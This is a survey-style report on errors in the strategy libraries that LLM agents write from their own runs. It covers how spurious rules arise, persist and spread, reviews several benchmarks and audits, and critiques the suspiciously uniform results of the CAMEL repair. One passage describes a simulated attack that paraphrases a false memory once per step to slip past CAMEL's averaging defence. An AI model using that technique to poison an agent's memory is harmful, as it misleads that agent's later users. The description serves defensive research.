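# Errors in the strategy libraries that LLM agents write for themselves: how they spread and how to audit them

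## How agents write and reuse their own strategies

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the controls of a game. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the task and the current state of the page or program, picks an action, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task finished or runs out of steps.

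By default, such an agent learns nothing from its work. Its model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) are fixed after training, and the text of one session is gone when the next begins. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has debugged the same kind of crash a hundred times and starts on the next as though it were new. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that write lessons from their past runs and read them before later ones. These lessons have various names, including insights, skills, workflows and reasoning memories. This report uses *rule* for any reusable lesson that an agent has drawn from its own runs and stored as text or code, and *strategy library* for the agent's stored collection of rules.

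Strategy libraries often improve an agent's performance. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) raised one model's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, from 40.5% to 48.8% by giving it a library of lessons it had written itself. But Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which self-written skills slightly lowered pass rates, while human-curated ones raised them. If an agent writes a mistaken rule into its library, the rule can steer later runs and reappear in the rules the agent writes from those runs.

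### The loop, step by step

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the loop in symbols, and a simplified version of its notation is enough to follow an error around it.

The agent gets a task τ and attempts it. The *trajectory* e is the full record of that run: what the agent saw, what it did and how the run ended. The ending, usually success or failure, also has a symbol of its own, y, because in many systems somebody or something has to judge it separately. All of this goes into the trajectory store M:

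M ← M ∪ {(τ, e, y)}

Then comes *distillation*. A model, often the same one that did the task, reads a selection H of records from M and writes a rule s from them:

s = φ(H), with H ⊆ M

The distillation step, φ, is a prompt and a call to a model. It is unrelated to the kind of distillation that trains a small model on the output of a large one. The new rule goes into the rule store S, which is the strategy library. Some systems append it, while others filter, merge or prune.

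When the next task arrives, *retrieval* chooses which items from the two stores to put into the agent's prompt:

C = R(τ, M ∪ S, B)

Here B is the retrieval budget, say five items, and C is the text the agent receives. Systems commonly retrieve by similarity. They turn each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and they take the items whose embeddings are nearest to that of the new task. The agent then acts with C in its prompt, the trajectory from that run goes into M, and the loop repeats.

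The weights do not change, so whatever the agent has learned is stored in M and S, and it affects behaviour only when some of it reaches the prompt. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Storage to Experience*, similarly define agent memory as an external store that connects the frozen knowledge in the weights with a changing environment. A retrieved rule is only an input to the model, so an agent may follow a bad rule or ignore a good one. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) notes that whatever Voyager, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory store, a language model still decides each step. All three systems are described below.

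### A run and the rule that comes out of it

Suppose an agent is given the ordinary task of downloading the October sales report from a web shop's administration site.

1. The agent opens the Reports page, chooses October and clicks Export. The page shows "Request timed out".
2. The agent opens the Orders page and sets its date filter to October.
3. The agent returns to the Reports page, chooses October and clicks Export. The file downloads.

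The run ends in success, and the agent writes a rule, with the causal words here in bold:

"The first export timed out. After I set the date filter on the Orders page, the export worked. **Always** set the filter first, **because unfiltered exports overload the server**."

Anyone can check the first two sentences against the trajectory, line by line, but the part about overloading the server appears nowhere in it. "Always" also implies a causal claim, since the advice makes sense only if the filter made the difference. It may have, or the server may have been busy for half a minute and a second click would have worked just as well. We can't tell which from the trajectory, because the agent never tried a second click without the filter.

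In practice, the checkable part of such a rule is the most likely to be lost. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted rules that would carry over to new tasks, so their distillation prompt includes the line "Do not mention the trials in the rules". The aim is sensible, because a lesson full of details from one run is of little use in another. But under that instruction the example becomes "Always set the date filter before exporting a report", and a later reader, human or model, cannot tell from the rule that it rests on a single run.

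### Systems that build libraries, 2023 to 2025

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft and stored each skill as a program. Before a program entered the library, the system ran it in the game, returned any errors to the model for another try, and asked a second instance of GPT-4 whether the program had achieved the task. When the model wrote code to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, the resulting error led it to craft a wooden axe instead.

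ExpeL, from the same year (the conference version appeared in 2024), stores general advice as rules in plain language. A model compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or reads a batch of successes from different tasks, and may then add, edit, upvote or downvote rules. Each rule starts with a count of two and is removed when the count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues included this safeguard because even successful runs can be misleading.

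*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores strategies as workflows. Each workflow contains a short description of a sub-task and the steps that completed it, with a placeholder such as "{product-name}" where the original run had "dry cat food". If no human-annotated examples are available, a model judges whether each run succeeded, and only runs judged successful become workflows.

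ReasoningBank writes up to three short items from each run, whether the run succeeded or failed. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. The same underlying model does the task, judges whether it succeeded and explains why. The system then adds the items to its store with no further check.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies in a "playbook" of short bullets, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model role does the tasks, another draws lessons from the runs, and a third turns the lessons into new bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. The counters collect evidence only once a bullet is in use, so they cannot be used to screen bullets before they are added.

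Before storing anything, these systems check at most whether a run succeeded or whether a program works. None of them repeats a task with and without the new rule, which would show whether the rule contributed to the success. Even Voyager's check, the strictest of the five, can let errors through, because a program can work and still contain a step that contributes nothing.

One early system, CLIN (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023), states causal claims explicitly in its lessons. It works in a text-based simulation of school science tasks such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. Its prompt makes the model write each lesson in one of two forms, "X is NECESSARY to Y" or "X DOES NOT CONTRIBUTE to Y", and add "may" to mark moderate to high uncertainty or "should" to mark low uncertainty. When Majumder and colleagues let the model write free-form advice instead, the average score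 fell by about 6 points.

This form helps an auditor because each entry names its supposed cause and effect and gives a rough degree of confidence, but the claims can still be false. A run in which the agent heats water with a lighter shows that the lighter was enough. Showing that it was necessary takes runs without the lighter, which the agent has only if it happened to try them. The choice between "may" and "should" is also the model's own judgement, based on the trials and scores in its prompt, and not a measurement.

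Commercial agents use parts of the same loop. Anthropic describes agents that regularly write notes to files outside the prompt and read them back later, and it released a test version of a memory tool for this purpose with its Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025. Some of these notes only record progress, like a to-do list. Others are rules in the full sense. For example, while playing Pokémon over thousands of steps, Claude kept notes on which attacks worked best against which opponents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also places files named CLAUDE.md in the prompt at the start, with no retrieval step to choose among their contents. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, discussed under human review, is similar.

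### Why a stored coincidence is worse than a passing one

A *spurious correlation* is a pair of things that occur together in the record although neither causes the other. The date filter and the working export may be an example. The next section covers the different kinds.

People and models often make this mistake, and within a single conversation it usually does little harm. The agent takes a needless detour or the user objects, and the session ends. Once the mistake is in S, it recurs whenever a task looks similar enough, affecting users who never saw the original run. It may also carry more authority than it did at first. When Zhao and colleagues moved rules from one set of tasks to another, they told the receiving agent in its prompt that it was "MANDATORY" to follow the rules as closely as possible.

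People can read a stored strategy, but they can't read a habit encoded in a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues count this among the strengths of their design, since a user can inspect a harmful rule and change or delete it. All auditing of libraries depends on this readability, but it helps only if somebody can tell which rules are harmful, and a spurious rule reads much like a sound one.

### Where an error can enter or spread

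Distillation is the obvious place for errors to enter, and they can enter before the model writes anything. If the system does not know how a run ended, it has to guess the outcome label y. Ouyang and colleagues compared their model judge with the true outcomes on WebArena's shopping tasks and found it right 72.7% of the time, so the distillation step got a wrong label for roughly one run in four. When the judge labels a failed run a success, the prompt asks the model to analyse why the run succeeded, and the model will explain a success that did not happen.

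It is less clear how much harm this does. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate and highest when it was 100% accurate. They interpret this as robustness to noise. The result could also mean that the agent makes little use of the content of its rules, and there is separate evidence for that possibility.

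Poor material had a larger effect in other experiments. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia, ExpeL answered 39% correctly, against 28% for the same kind of agent without a library. When Zhao and colleagues also gave the distillation step the agent's own reflections on its failures, accuracy dropped to 29%. They suspect that some of the reflections contained invented explanations. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents. Their agent scored 70.7% with no playbook and 76.7% with one that it updated during the task using the correct answers. When it updated the playbook without those answers, it scored 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that without reliable feedback, "spurious or misleading signals" can pollute the playbook, although on a second financial benchmark the playbook helped even without the answers.

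How long a bad rule lasts depends on how the system stores its rules. An append-only system keeps every rule, and its store grows quickly, as *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) observes of ReasoningBank. Voting on rules offers some protection, but ExpeL's prompt reserves downvotes for rules that contradict or duplicate others. This checks whether the rules agree with each other, so a wrong rule passes if it agrees with the rest. A correct rule that contradicts two older wrong ones could even be removed.

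Rewriting the whole library, by contrast, can lose correct entries. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with an earlier system on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one update, the model compressed its memory from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. Their own system therefore makes small local edits, which preserve bad entries as well as good ones.

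Retrieval can turn a reasonable rule into a harmful one by supplying it at the wrong moment. CLIN had to boil gallium, a metal that needs an oven or a blast furnace. Its memory held one rule that activating the stove should be necessary to boil a substance, and another that a different heat source may be necessary if the first is too weak. The agent kept retrieving the stove rule and failing, although the other, more hedged rule would have helped. Outdated rules pose a related problem. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can remain close in meaning to the task at hand, so a similarity search can still retrieve it. ExpeL puts its entire list of rules in every prompt instead of selecting among them, so a wrong rule reaches every task. *Error propagation* occurs when an agent retrieves a stored error, follows it and does worse as a result.

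Agents also distill new strategies from tasks in which they used old ones. Wang, Mao and colleagues describe a useful case of this, which they call a snowball effect. Their agent first wrote a workflow for finding a place on a map by its name. Later, when a task asked for a zip code, the agent followed that workflow for the opening steps, added a few more, and stored the result as a new, longer workflow. A mistaken step can spread the same way. When the agent with the sales report sets its pointless filter and the export works, the new trajectory records another success with the filter, which the agent may take as confirmation of that step when it next distills its strategies.

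Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this *error reproduction* and write it as a chain:

s → e → H → s′

An error in an old rule s can pass into a new rule s′ through the agent's records. The old rule shapes a trajectory e, which ends up among the records H that the model reads when it distills s′. The model can repeat the error without seeing s, because e contains the actions that the agent took under the influence of s. Deleting s from the library S leaves e in the memory M, where the next distillation can find it.

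## A benchmark of spurious correlations in agent memory

Suppose a coding agent has made 40 runs on similar tasks. It read the project's README first in 30 of them and went straight to the code in the other 10.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| README first | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Straight to the code | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The agent did equally well either way, so this record gives no reason to think that reading the README helped. But some systems, such as Agent Workflow Memory, distill strategies only from runs that a judge has marked as successes. The agent read the README first in 24 of the 32 successes here, or 75%. A model that looks for what those 32 runs share may write "read the README first" as a cause of success.

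To judge that rule, the model would need the difference between two success rates:

P(success | README) − P(success | no README) = 24/30 − 8/10 = 0

The 32 successes give only P(README | success) = 24/32 = 0.75, which reflects how often this agent reads READMEs. Including the eight failures would have made this clear, because the agent also read the README first in six of them (75%). *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) treats this kind of omission as survivorship bias and lists the "selective storage of winners" among its effects on an agent's memory.

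Models may infer a false effect even from records that include the failures. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave three models complete records for 1,000 medical scenarios. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients, who recovered as often without a treatment as with it. The models rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), and the right answer was 0. GPT-4o-Mini's ratings averaged 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33. Carro and colleagues concede that a model may simply avoid the ends of a scale. The three models date from 2024, but *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models inferred unsupported relationships more often than human participants did in three tasks adapted from cognitive psychology.

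If an agent succeeds equally often whether or not it reads the README, reading it may still help, since the agent may be reading it mainly on hard tasks.

### Three patterns behind a false link

The full README record contains no correlation, but other false rules rest on a spurious correlation that is in the record. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), by researchers at Binghamton University, Oakland University and the University of Pennsylvania, tests agents on three patterns of this kind. It describes them with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second.

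One pattern is a recorded common cause, which the paper calls "explicit confounding". Suppose an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, has to heat some food and put it somewhere. The task type causes retrieval to return past runs that mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to microwave" a correct action. An agent that often sees the two together may learn the shortcut of going to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one. The shortcut fails when the agent retrieves such a memory during a task that needs no heating. Since the record includes the task type, an auditor can expose the false link by comparing only runs of the same type.

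That comparison is impossible when the common cause is unrecorded ("unmeasured confounding"). In one of the paper's examples, well-tuned agents tend to explore a room in a spiral and also tend to succeed, so spirals are correlated with success. Nothing in memory describes how well an agent is tuned, so there is no way to separate the effect of the spiral from the effect of the tuning.

Selection on a shared effect, which statisticians call collider bias, comes from choosing which runs to keep. For example, suppose a bug-fixing agent succeeds if it reads the error log, if the user's report names the faulty file, or both. Each happens in half of all runs and neither affects the other, but the system stores only the successful runs.

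| | Runs | Outcome | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log read, file named | 10 | success | 10 |
| Log read, file not named | 10 | success | 10 |
| Log not read, file named | 10 | success | 10 |
| Log not read, file not named | 10 | failure | 0 |

Over all 40 runs, the agent reads the log half the time, whether or not the report names the file. Among the 30 stored runs, it reads the log in 10 of the 20 where the report names the file, and in all 10 of the others. In the stored runs, the report naming the file and the agent reading the log therefore have a correlation of −0.5, although they are independent over all 40. A model distilling rules from the stored runs might wrongly conclude that the agent skips the log because the report names the file.

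The direction of such a link depends on how the two causes combine. Let s₁₁ be the chance that the system stores a run with both causes present, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the chances with only one of them, and s₀₀ the chance with neither. If the causes are independent overall, their odds ratio among the stored runs is

(s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

A ratio of 1 means no link, a lower ratio means a negative link and a higher ratio means a positive one. In the bug-fixing case s₀₀ is 0, so the ratio is 0 and the link is negative. The link is positive only when the two causes have a disproportionately larger effect together than separately. For instance, the ratio is 2 if the chance is 0.9 with both causes, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.2 with neither.

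This matters for the benchmark because the links in its collider examples are supposed to be positive. In one example, correct heating and a start in the kitchen both make a science experiment shorter. Retrieval favours short runs, so the agent supposedly comes to associate kitchens with success. But if either cause alone were enough to make a run short, then among the short runs, those that began in the kitchen would have correct heating less often than those that began elsewhere.

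Models can handle this structure in simple settings. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that many current models reason in a fairly rule-like way about two causes of one effect, but it leaves open how far results from such laboratory-style tasks apply to reasoning under real uncertainty. An agent with a library of successes faces a harder task because the library contains no record of the runs that the system discarded.

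### How the researchers found false pairs

To build test questions, the researchers looked for pairs of spuriously correlated variables in trajectories. They cut each trajectory into steps, starting a new one whenever the agent reads from or writes to memory. Each step's variables are the query, the state of the memory, the agent's reasoning and its response. Facts about the whole run, such as the task type, are also variables.

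They then connect these variables in a graph. According to the main text, they do this by rule: nothing can affect an earlier step, recorded actions lead to the observations recorded with them, and facts about the run lead to the steps they govern. The appendix describes a statistical search, the PC algorithm, with rules like these as constraints. PC starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent once some of the others are held constant, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. The researchers fix the arrows they already know before the search begins, such as the one from cooling a tomato to its temperature, which follows from ALFWorld's definitions. FCI, an extension of PC, flags pairs that seem to share a hidden cause.

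Any two variables with a statistically significant association but no path of arrows between them are candidates for a false pair. A candidate has to pass two checks before it enters the benchmark. One is to hold the suspected common cause C constant and see whether the association between X and Y disappears. For numerical variables, the researchers calculate a partial correlation:

ρ(XY·C) = (ρ(XY) − ρ(XC) ρ(YC)) / (√(1 − ρ(XC)²) √(1 − ρ(YC)²))

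In ALFWorld, going to the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success, but this fell to 0.03 when the researchers controlled for task type. This could happen if, for example, both variables had a correlation of 0.78 with task type. The partial correlation would then be (0.62 − 0.78²) / (1 − 0.78²) ≈ 0.012 / 0.39 ≈ 0.03.

The other check is an intervention. The researchers produce one set of trajectories in which the common cause stays fixed and another in which it varies, and a false link should show up only where it varies. In the two simulated environments they replay the runs with the variable clamped. For the conversation and shopping data they have an LLM rewrite the relevant passage, which is a looser test, since the rewriting model may change more than it should. (A second model looks for inconsistencies.)

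Unrecorded causes are the weak point, because nobody can hold constant something that is missing from the data. The researchers substitute a measured stand-in and note the remaining uncertainty. This matters for the spiral example, where the benchmark counts "yes" as the spurious answer to whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral. But a spiral may well be a sensible way to search a room, in which case "yes" is at least partly right.

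The procedure yields 21,972 pairs. Of these, 10,545 come from the shopping data, for which the researchers had 81 logged runs and about 12,000 written instructions. Many pairs must therefore share the same few runs, so the total overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### Spurious reasoning with and without memory

The benchmark's four datasets are ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (school science experiments), LoCoMo (conversations that stretch over weeks or months) and WebShop (shopping from a large catalogue). The researchers tested four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve entries by embedding similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph store entries as linked nodes and follow the links. The researchers paired each system with three open models of moderate size, Llama-4-Maverick-17B, Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

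The researchers planted the false pairs in the memory records and then asked the agent questions that invited it to use them. One question was "Given the agent visited the fridge first, will this task succeed?", to which the spurious answer is yes. About 40% of the questions came in the middle of a task and the rest at the end. They separately measured accuracy on the original tasks with clean memory.

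These are the results for Qwen, in per cent. Each cell gives the figure without memory, followed by the range across the four memory systems. The last three columns are rates of spurious reasoning, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Task accuracy | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selection on a shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51.9 → 63.7–86.2 | 10.6 → 39.5–52.7 | 7.3 → 61.8–77.4 | 15.8 → 33.2–45.8 |
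| ScienceWorld | 38.1 → 61.7–82.6 | 11.7 → 34.8–47.5 | 21.4 → 46.2–62.3 | 9.6 → 49.5–74.6 |
| LoCoMo | 27.4 → 31.9–74.1 | 7.9 → 43.7–71.5 | 12.6 → 42.6–88.2 | 18.5 → 31.8–58.7 |
| WebShop | 29.7 → 44.3–83.5 | 14.3 → 51.4–63.8 | 8.9 → 38.7–52.1 | 11.7 → 62.5–86.4 |

With every memory system, agents were more accurate on the ordinary tasks but also used spurious reasoning far more often. Across all three models, the rate of spurious reasoning with memory ranged from 24.9% (Llama with A-Mem on ALFWorld) to 93.8% (Mistral with AriGraph on LoCoMo).

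The researchers' explanation is that a system that is good at finding relevant entries is equally good at finding misleading ones, because the same matching process finds both. This fits AriGraph, which gave Qwen its highest accuracy on ALFWorld and WebShop but also its highest rates of spurious reasoning. Mem0's results on LoCoMo don't fit, because it raised Qwen's accuracy by only 4.5 points, to 31.9%, yet the agent was misled by 71.5% of the false links with a recorded common cause.

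*The Trap of Trajectory* also calls unrecorded common causes the dominant weakness of all four systems, except on LoCoMo. That holds for Llama in every case, but the results for Qwen and Mistral are more mixed. Across the three models, unrecorded common causes had the highest rate in 24 of the 36 combinations of model, memory system and dataset. On WebShop, Qwen did worst on selection effects with all four systems. The ranking depends on the model and the task, so an auditor should look for more than one pattern.

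The researchers also tracked how errors spread within a single run after an agent retrieved a false entry. Accuracy dropped on the next decisions and sometimes partly recovered. The pattern differed in each system.

### CAMEL, a repair that works on the embeddings

The paper proposes a repair called CAMEL, which changes how a system stores and ranks its entries but leaves their text alone. It starts from the idea that an entry's embedding h is a sum of parts:

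h = h(content) + h(context) + noise

Entries from the same step share a context, such as "at the countertop, holding nothing". When the agent writes a new entry, CAMEL therefore subtracts μ, the average embedding of the entries already written in that step:

h̃ = h − μ

The remainder should mostly reflect the entry's own content, so two memories no longer count as similar merely because the agent wrote them in similar circumstances. But the average starts at zero in each step, so the first entry of every step goes in uncorrected, and the subtraction does nothing in a step with only one entry.

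The researchers exploited this gap in a simulated attack by paraphrasing one false link several times and putting one version in each step, so that no step's average captured it. Among the attacks on A-Mem, this kind caused the largest drops in accuracy. Even without an attacker, an agent that writes down the same mistaken lesson once per run, as the one with the date filter might, will spread it thinly over many steps.

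To counter selection effects, CAMEL may consider whether an entry is new when deciding whether to store it, but never how the run ended. An embedding memory counts as new unless it exactly matches an existing entry, so in practice the system keeps nearly everything, including failures. This rule would preserve the README agent's eight failed runs, but something would still have to compare them with the successful ones.

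At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions in the embedding space along which entries differ more between steps than within them. It treats these directions, v₁ to v_L, as context and gives each retrieved entry m a score:

σ(m) = median of |⟨v₁, h̃⟩|, …, |⟨v_L, h̃⟩|

A high score means that the entry's embedding lies largely along the context directions. CAMEL puts the retrieved entries with low scores first but doesn't drop any, so a false entry among the top ten still reaches the prompt, only further down.

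With Llama and A-Mem on ALFWorld, reported accuracy rises from 58.4% to 66.0%. The rate of spurious reasoning falls from 31.7% to 12.7% for recorded common causes, from 48.3% to 29.0% for unrecorded ones, and from 24.9% to 6.5% for selection effects.

These figures have a serious problem. For Qwen and Mistral, the difference between the results with and without CAMEL is identical in all 32 combinations of memory system and dataset. Accuracy rises by exactly 7.6 points, and the three rates fall by exactly 19.0, 19.3 and 18.4 points. For Llama, the rate for unrecorded causes falls by exactly 19.3 points in all 16 combinations. Yet the paper gives standard deviations between runs of up to 11 points, and separate measurements that noisy would not agree to a tenth of a point 32 times. Adding fixed amounts to the baseline results would produce this pattern, which the paper does not explain. The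 researchers have released their code, but until somebody reruns it and gets independent numbers, the reported gains are not good evidence that CAMEL works. The baseline results come from the same tables, so they deserve some caution too.

### What the no-memory baseline could not see

Even if we accept the baseline results, the comparison between agents with and without memory is less informative than it looks. The researchers put the false pairs only in the memory records, so the baseline, which is the bare model with no memory, never saw them. The agents with memory gave more spurious answers than the baseline, as we would expect of agents that had read false evidence.

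Two further tests would have helped. One is to ask the same questions of an agent with clean memory, to see whether memory alone makes spurious answers more likely. The paper reports how accurate such agents are on ordinary tasks but not how often they reason spuriously. The other is to paste the false records straight into the prompt of a model without a memory system. If that model did just as badly, the cause would be the false records themselves and not anything particular to agent memory. Without these tests, the data don't fully support the claim that memory "amplifies" spurious patterns.

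A different benchmark, *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), does include the clean-memory test. It gives models a long conversation and then a question to which an earlier habit no longer applies. In one example, the user has insisted on a strict XML template for production work and later wants a single number for a quick local check. A model with the conversation in memory returns the whole template. On one subset of such tasks, the score was 92.3% with no memory, 94.4% with a history that contained no trap and 31.1% with a history that did, so the trap accounts for the whole drop. The memories in this benchmark are mostly true statements that the model applies too widely, so the result does not carry over directly to false causal links. But it does make it more likely that the planted content, rather than the presence of a memory, caused the high rates in the other study.

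Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made an even tighter comparison in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained agents on a mixture of factual and mathematical questions, with an irrelevant tag on all the factual ones, then gave them school-level maths problems with and without the tag. After training with a tag that resembled a web-index label, an agent called the search tool on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. That shortcut is in the model's weights, not in a library, but the method would work equally well for testing stored rules.

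*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the question in a way that should, or should not, affect how a memory applies, then measures whether the model's internal activations shift accordingly. Given a randomly chosen false memory and a randomly chosen faithful one, the method ranks the false one as more suspect 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of error. The paper also found that monitoring only the model's answers often failed to detect the problem. However, the method needs access to the activations, which users of closed commercial models do not have.

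Planting the false links also limits what the benchmark can show about strategy libraries. It measures how readily an agent goes along with a false link already in its records, but does not estimate how often agents write such links themselves. The planted items are also memory records rather than rules that an agent has distilled. Other work shows that agents do write misleading lessons without any planting. In an experiment in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), models wrote a lesson after the better of two tools had failed by chance. Fresh sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note.

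## What agents get wrong when they explain their own runs

In the experiment with the two tools, the researcher knew that the better tool had failed by chance, but on real tasks nobody knows in advance why a run failed. To find out how often agents base a rule on a wrong explanation, somebody has to diagnose the same runs again with better evidence and compare the two diagnoses. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 33 failed runs.

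### One set of failures, two diagnoses

Trace2Skill writes rules for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. In the spreadsheet experiments, an agent attempts 200 tasks once each, and a model called the analyst then investigates each failure. The analyst can open the input and output files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix before it proposes a rule. If it can't explain the failure, the system discards the case. For comparison, Ni and colleagues also tried an analyst that reads only the log of the run and proposes a rule in a single step, which is how ReasoningBank and several other systems learn from failures.

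The two analysts strongly agreed on 4 of the 33 failures (12%) and clearly disagreed on 18 (55%), about either the cause or the rule to write. Much of the difference concerned parse errors, the messages that appear when a program cannot read text it has received. When the log contained a parse error, the analyst who had only the log named it as the main cause in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the analyst with access to the files.

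Parse errors are easy to blame because their messages stay in the log even if the agent fixes them at the next step. The better-equipped analyst found causes such as writing to the wrong cells, leaving formulas with outdated values and damaging the workbook's structure. Such mistakes can ruin the result without producing an error message.

In one case, the log-only analyst gave three causes for the failure of a run whose output was correct. Presumably the run had been wrongly marked as a failure. The model supplied reasons for the outcome it was given, as also happens when ReasoningBank's judge marks a failed run as a success.

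The audit covered only 33 cases, so a disagreement rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The parse-error figures of 57% and 14% come from a subset of unspecified size, and could be as few as four cases and one case out of seven. Ni and colleagues also did the judging themselves, and one of the two methods was their own. Disagreement doesn't establish which analyst is right, since both could be wrong, or both could have found a real cause and proposed different rules for it.

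No one audited the explanations of success this way. Trace2Skill has a model read each successful run once, without checking why the run succeeded. The rule about the date filter came from a successful run.

Better diagnosis usually led to better rules. Ni and colleagues compared the two analysts in four settings, averaging over several spreadsheet and table-reading tests in each. The rules from the analyst with file access scored higher in three settings (36.2 against 28.0, 32.6 against 28.8, and 34.5 against 26.5) and slightly lower in the fourth (26.0 against 26.6). Results on single tests varied more, in both directions. A rule can help even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, since advice such as "reopen the file and check it before submitting" is sensible whatever caused the failure.

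After the diagnosis, Trace2Skill merges the proposed rules and tells the model to prefer those that recur across many runs. This should remove an analyst's one-off mistakes, but it doesn't protect against habitual ones, such as blaming parse errors, because they also recur across many runs. The better analyst needs the correct answer, which an agent doing real work rarely has.

### Rules that work on the tasks they came from

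A rule based on a wrong explanation can still fit the runs that produced it, so a fair test needs tasks where the explanation matters. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, with 180 tasks grouped into 30 families of six. The tasks span six environments, including debugging code, calling web services and handling email. An agent learns from three tasks in each family and is then tested on the other three with its library frozen. One of these places the same problem in a different context, one contains a misleading shortcut, and one requires the agent to combine several skills.

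In one family of tasks, the agent learns to retry a request when a server is temporarily overloaded. In the shortcut task, requests fail because the agent's login token has expired, so retrying is useless until it gets a new one. An agent that learned "if a request fails, try again" has a rule that fits all its earlier successes but omits why retrying worked, which is that the overload was temporary.

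Lei and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken them all. The table gives the average change in success on the frozen test tasks, compared with the same models without a library. "Curated" libraries start from rules that the researchers drafted with a model's help and edited by hand.

| Library | Change (percentage points) | Models better / same / worse |
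|---|---|---|
| Self-written before any run | −2.56 | 3 / 2 / 5 |
| Self-written, revised after failures | −2.56 | 1 / 1 / 8 |
| Self-written, updated after every run | +0.44 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| Curated, never changed | −2.44 | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Curated, revised after failures | −0.67 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| Curated, updated after every run | +0.78 | 4 / 3 / 3 |

With 90 test tasks and ten models, each row covers 900 attempts. The gain of 0.44 points is four extra successes, which could easily be luck. The loss of 2.56 points with self-written rules revised after failures is 23 fewer successes, and it's more convincing because eight of the ten models did worse.

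The loss was larger on the shortcut tasks. Average success across the ten models was 43.7% without a library, 41.0% with self-written rules updated after every run, and 38.3% with self-written rules revised only after failures. Testing on familiar tasks can be misleading. With self-written rules revised after failures, Claude Opus 4.6 did 10.0 points better when it repeated the learning tasks but 5.6 points worse on the frozen tasks.

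Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in their curated rules so that agents would have something to learn. The rules cover the basic version of each task and little else, so their poor result when left unchanged need not contradict the earlier benchmark on which human-curated skills helped.

Agents did best when they could read summaries of their earlier runs but no rules. Their success rate on the frozen tasks was 37.6%, against 34.7% with no memory. Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation discards details that agents could have used. That is plausible, but wrong explanations in the rules would produce the same pattern, because a summary records what happened and lets the agent interpret it afresh. So would correct rules that the agent failed to apply. The benchmark therefore shows that self-written rules often fail to carry over, but not how many are false.

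### Comparing a success with a failure

The agent with the sales report had only one run to learn from. If it had run the same task five times, it might have skipped the date filter in some runs, and its record would show whether those exports failed.

*SkillCAT* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea at the writing step. Its agent attempts each task five times. If some runs succeed and others fail, the system picks one of each at random, and a model looks for the point where they diverge. The model then writes down the evidence, the cause of the failure and a lesson. Both runs have the same task, tools and grading, so differences in task difficulty, a common source of spurious correlation, can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues) also derives rules by contrasting successful and failed runs.

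On SpreadsheetBench, a set of real spreadsheet problems, an agent with the full system solved 55.0% of the held-out tasks. Without the contrast step it solved 32.5%. More runs per task helped only up to a point:

| Runs per task | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% |
| 5 | 55.0% |
| 7 | 46.0% |
| 9 | 41.5% |

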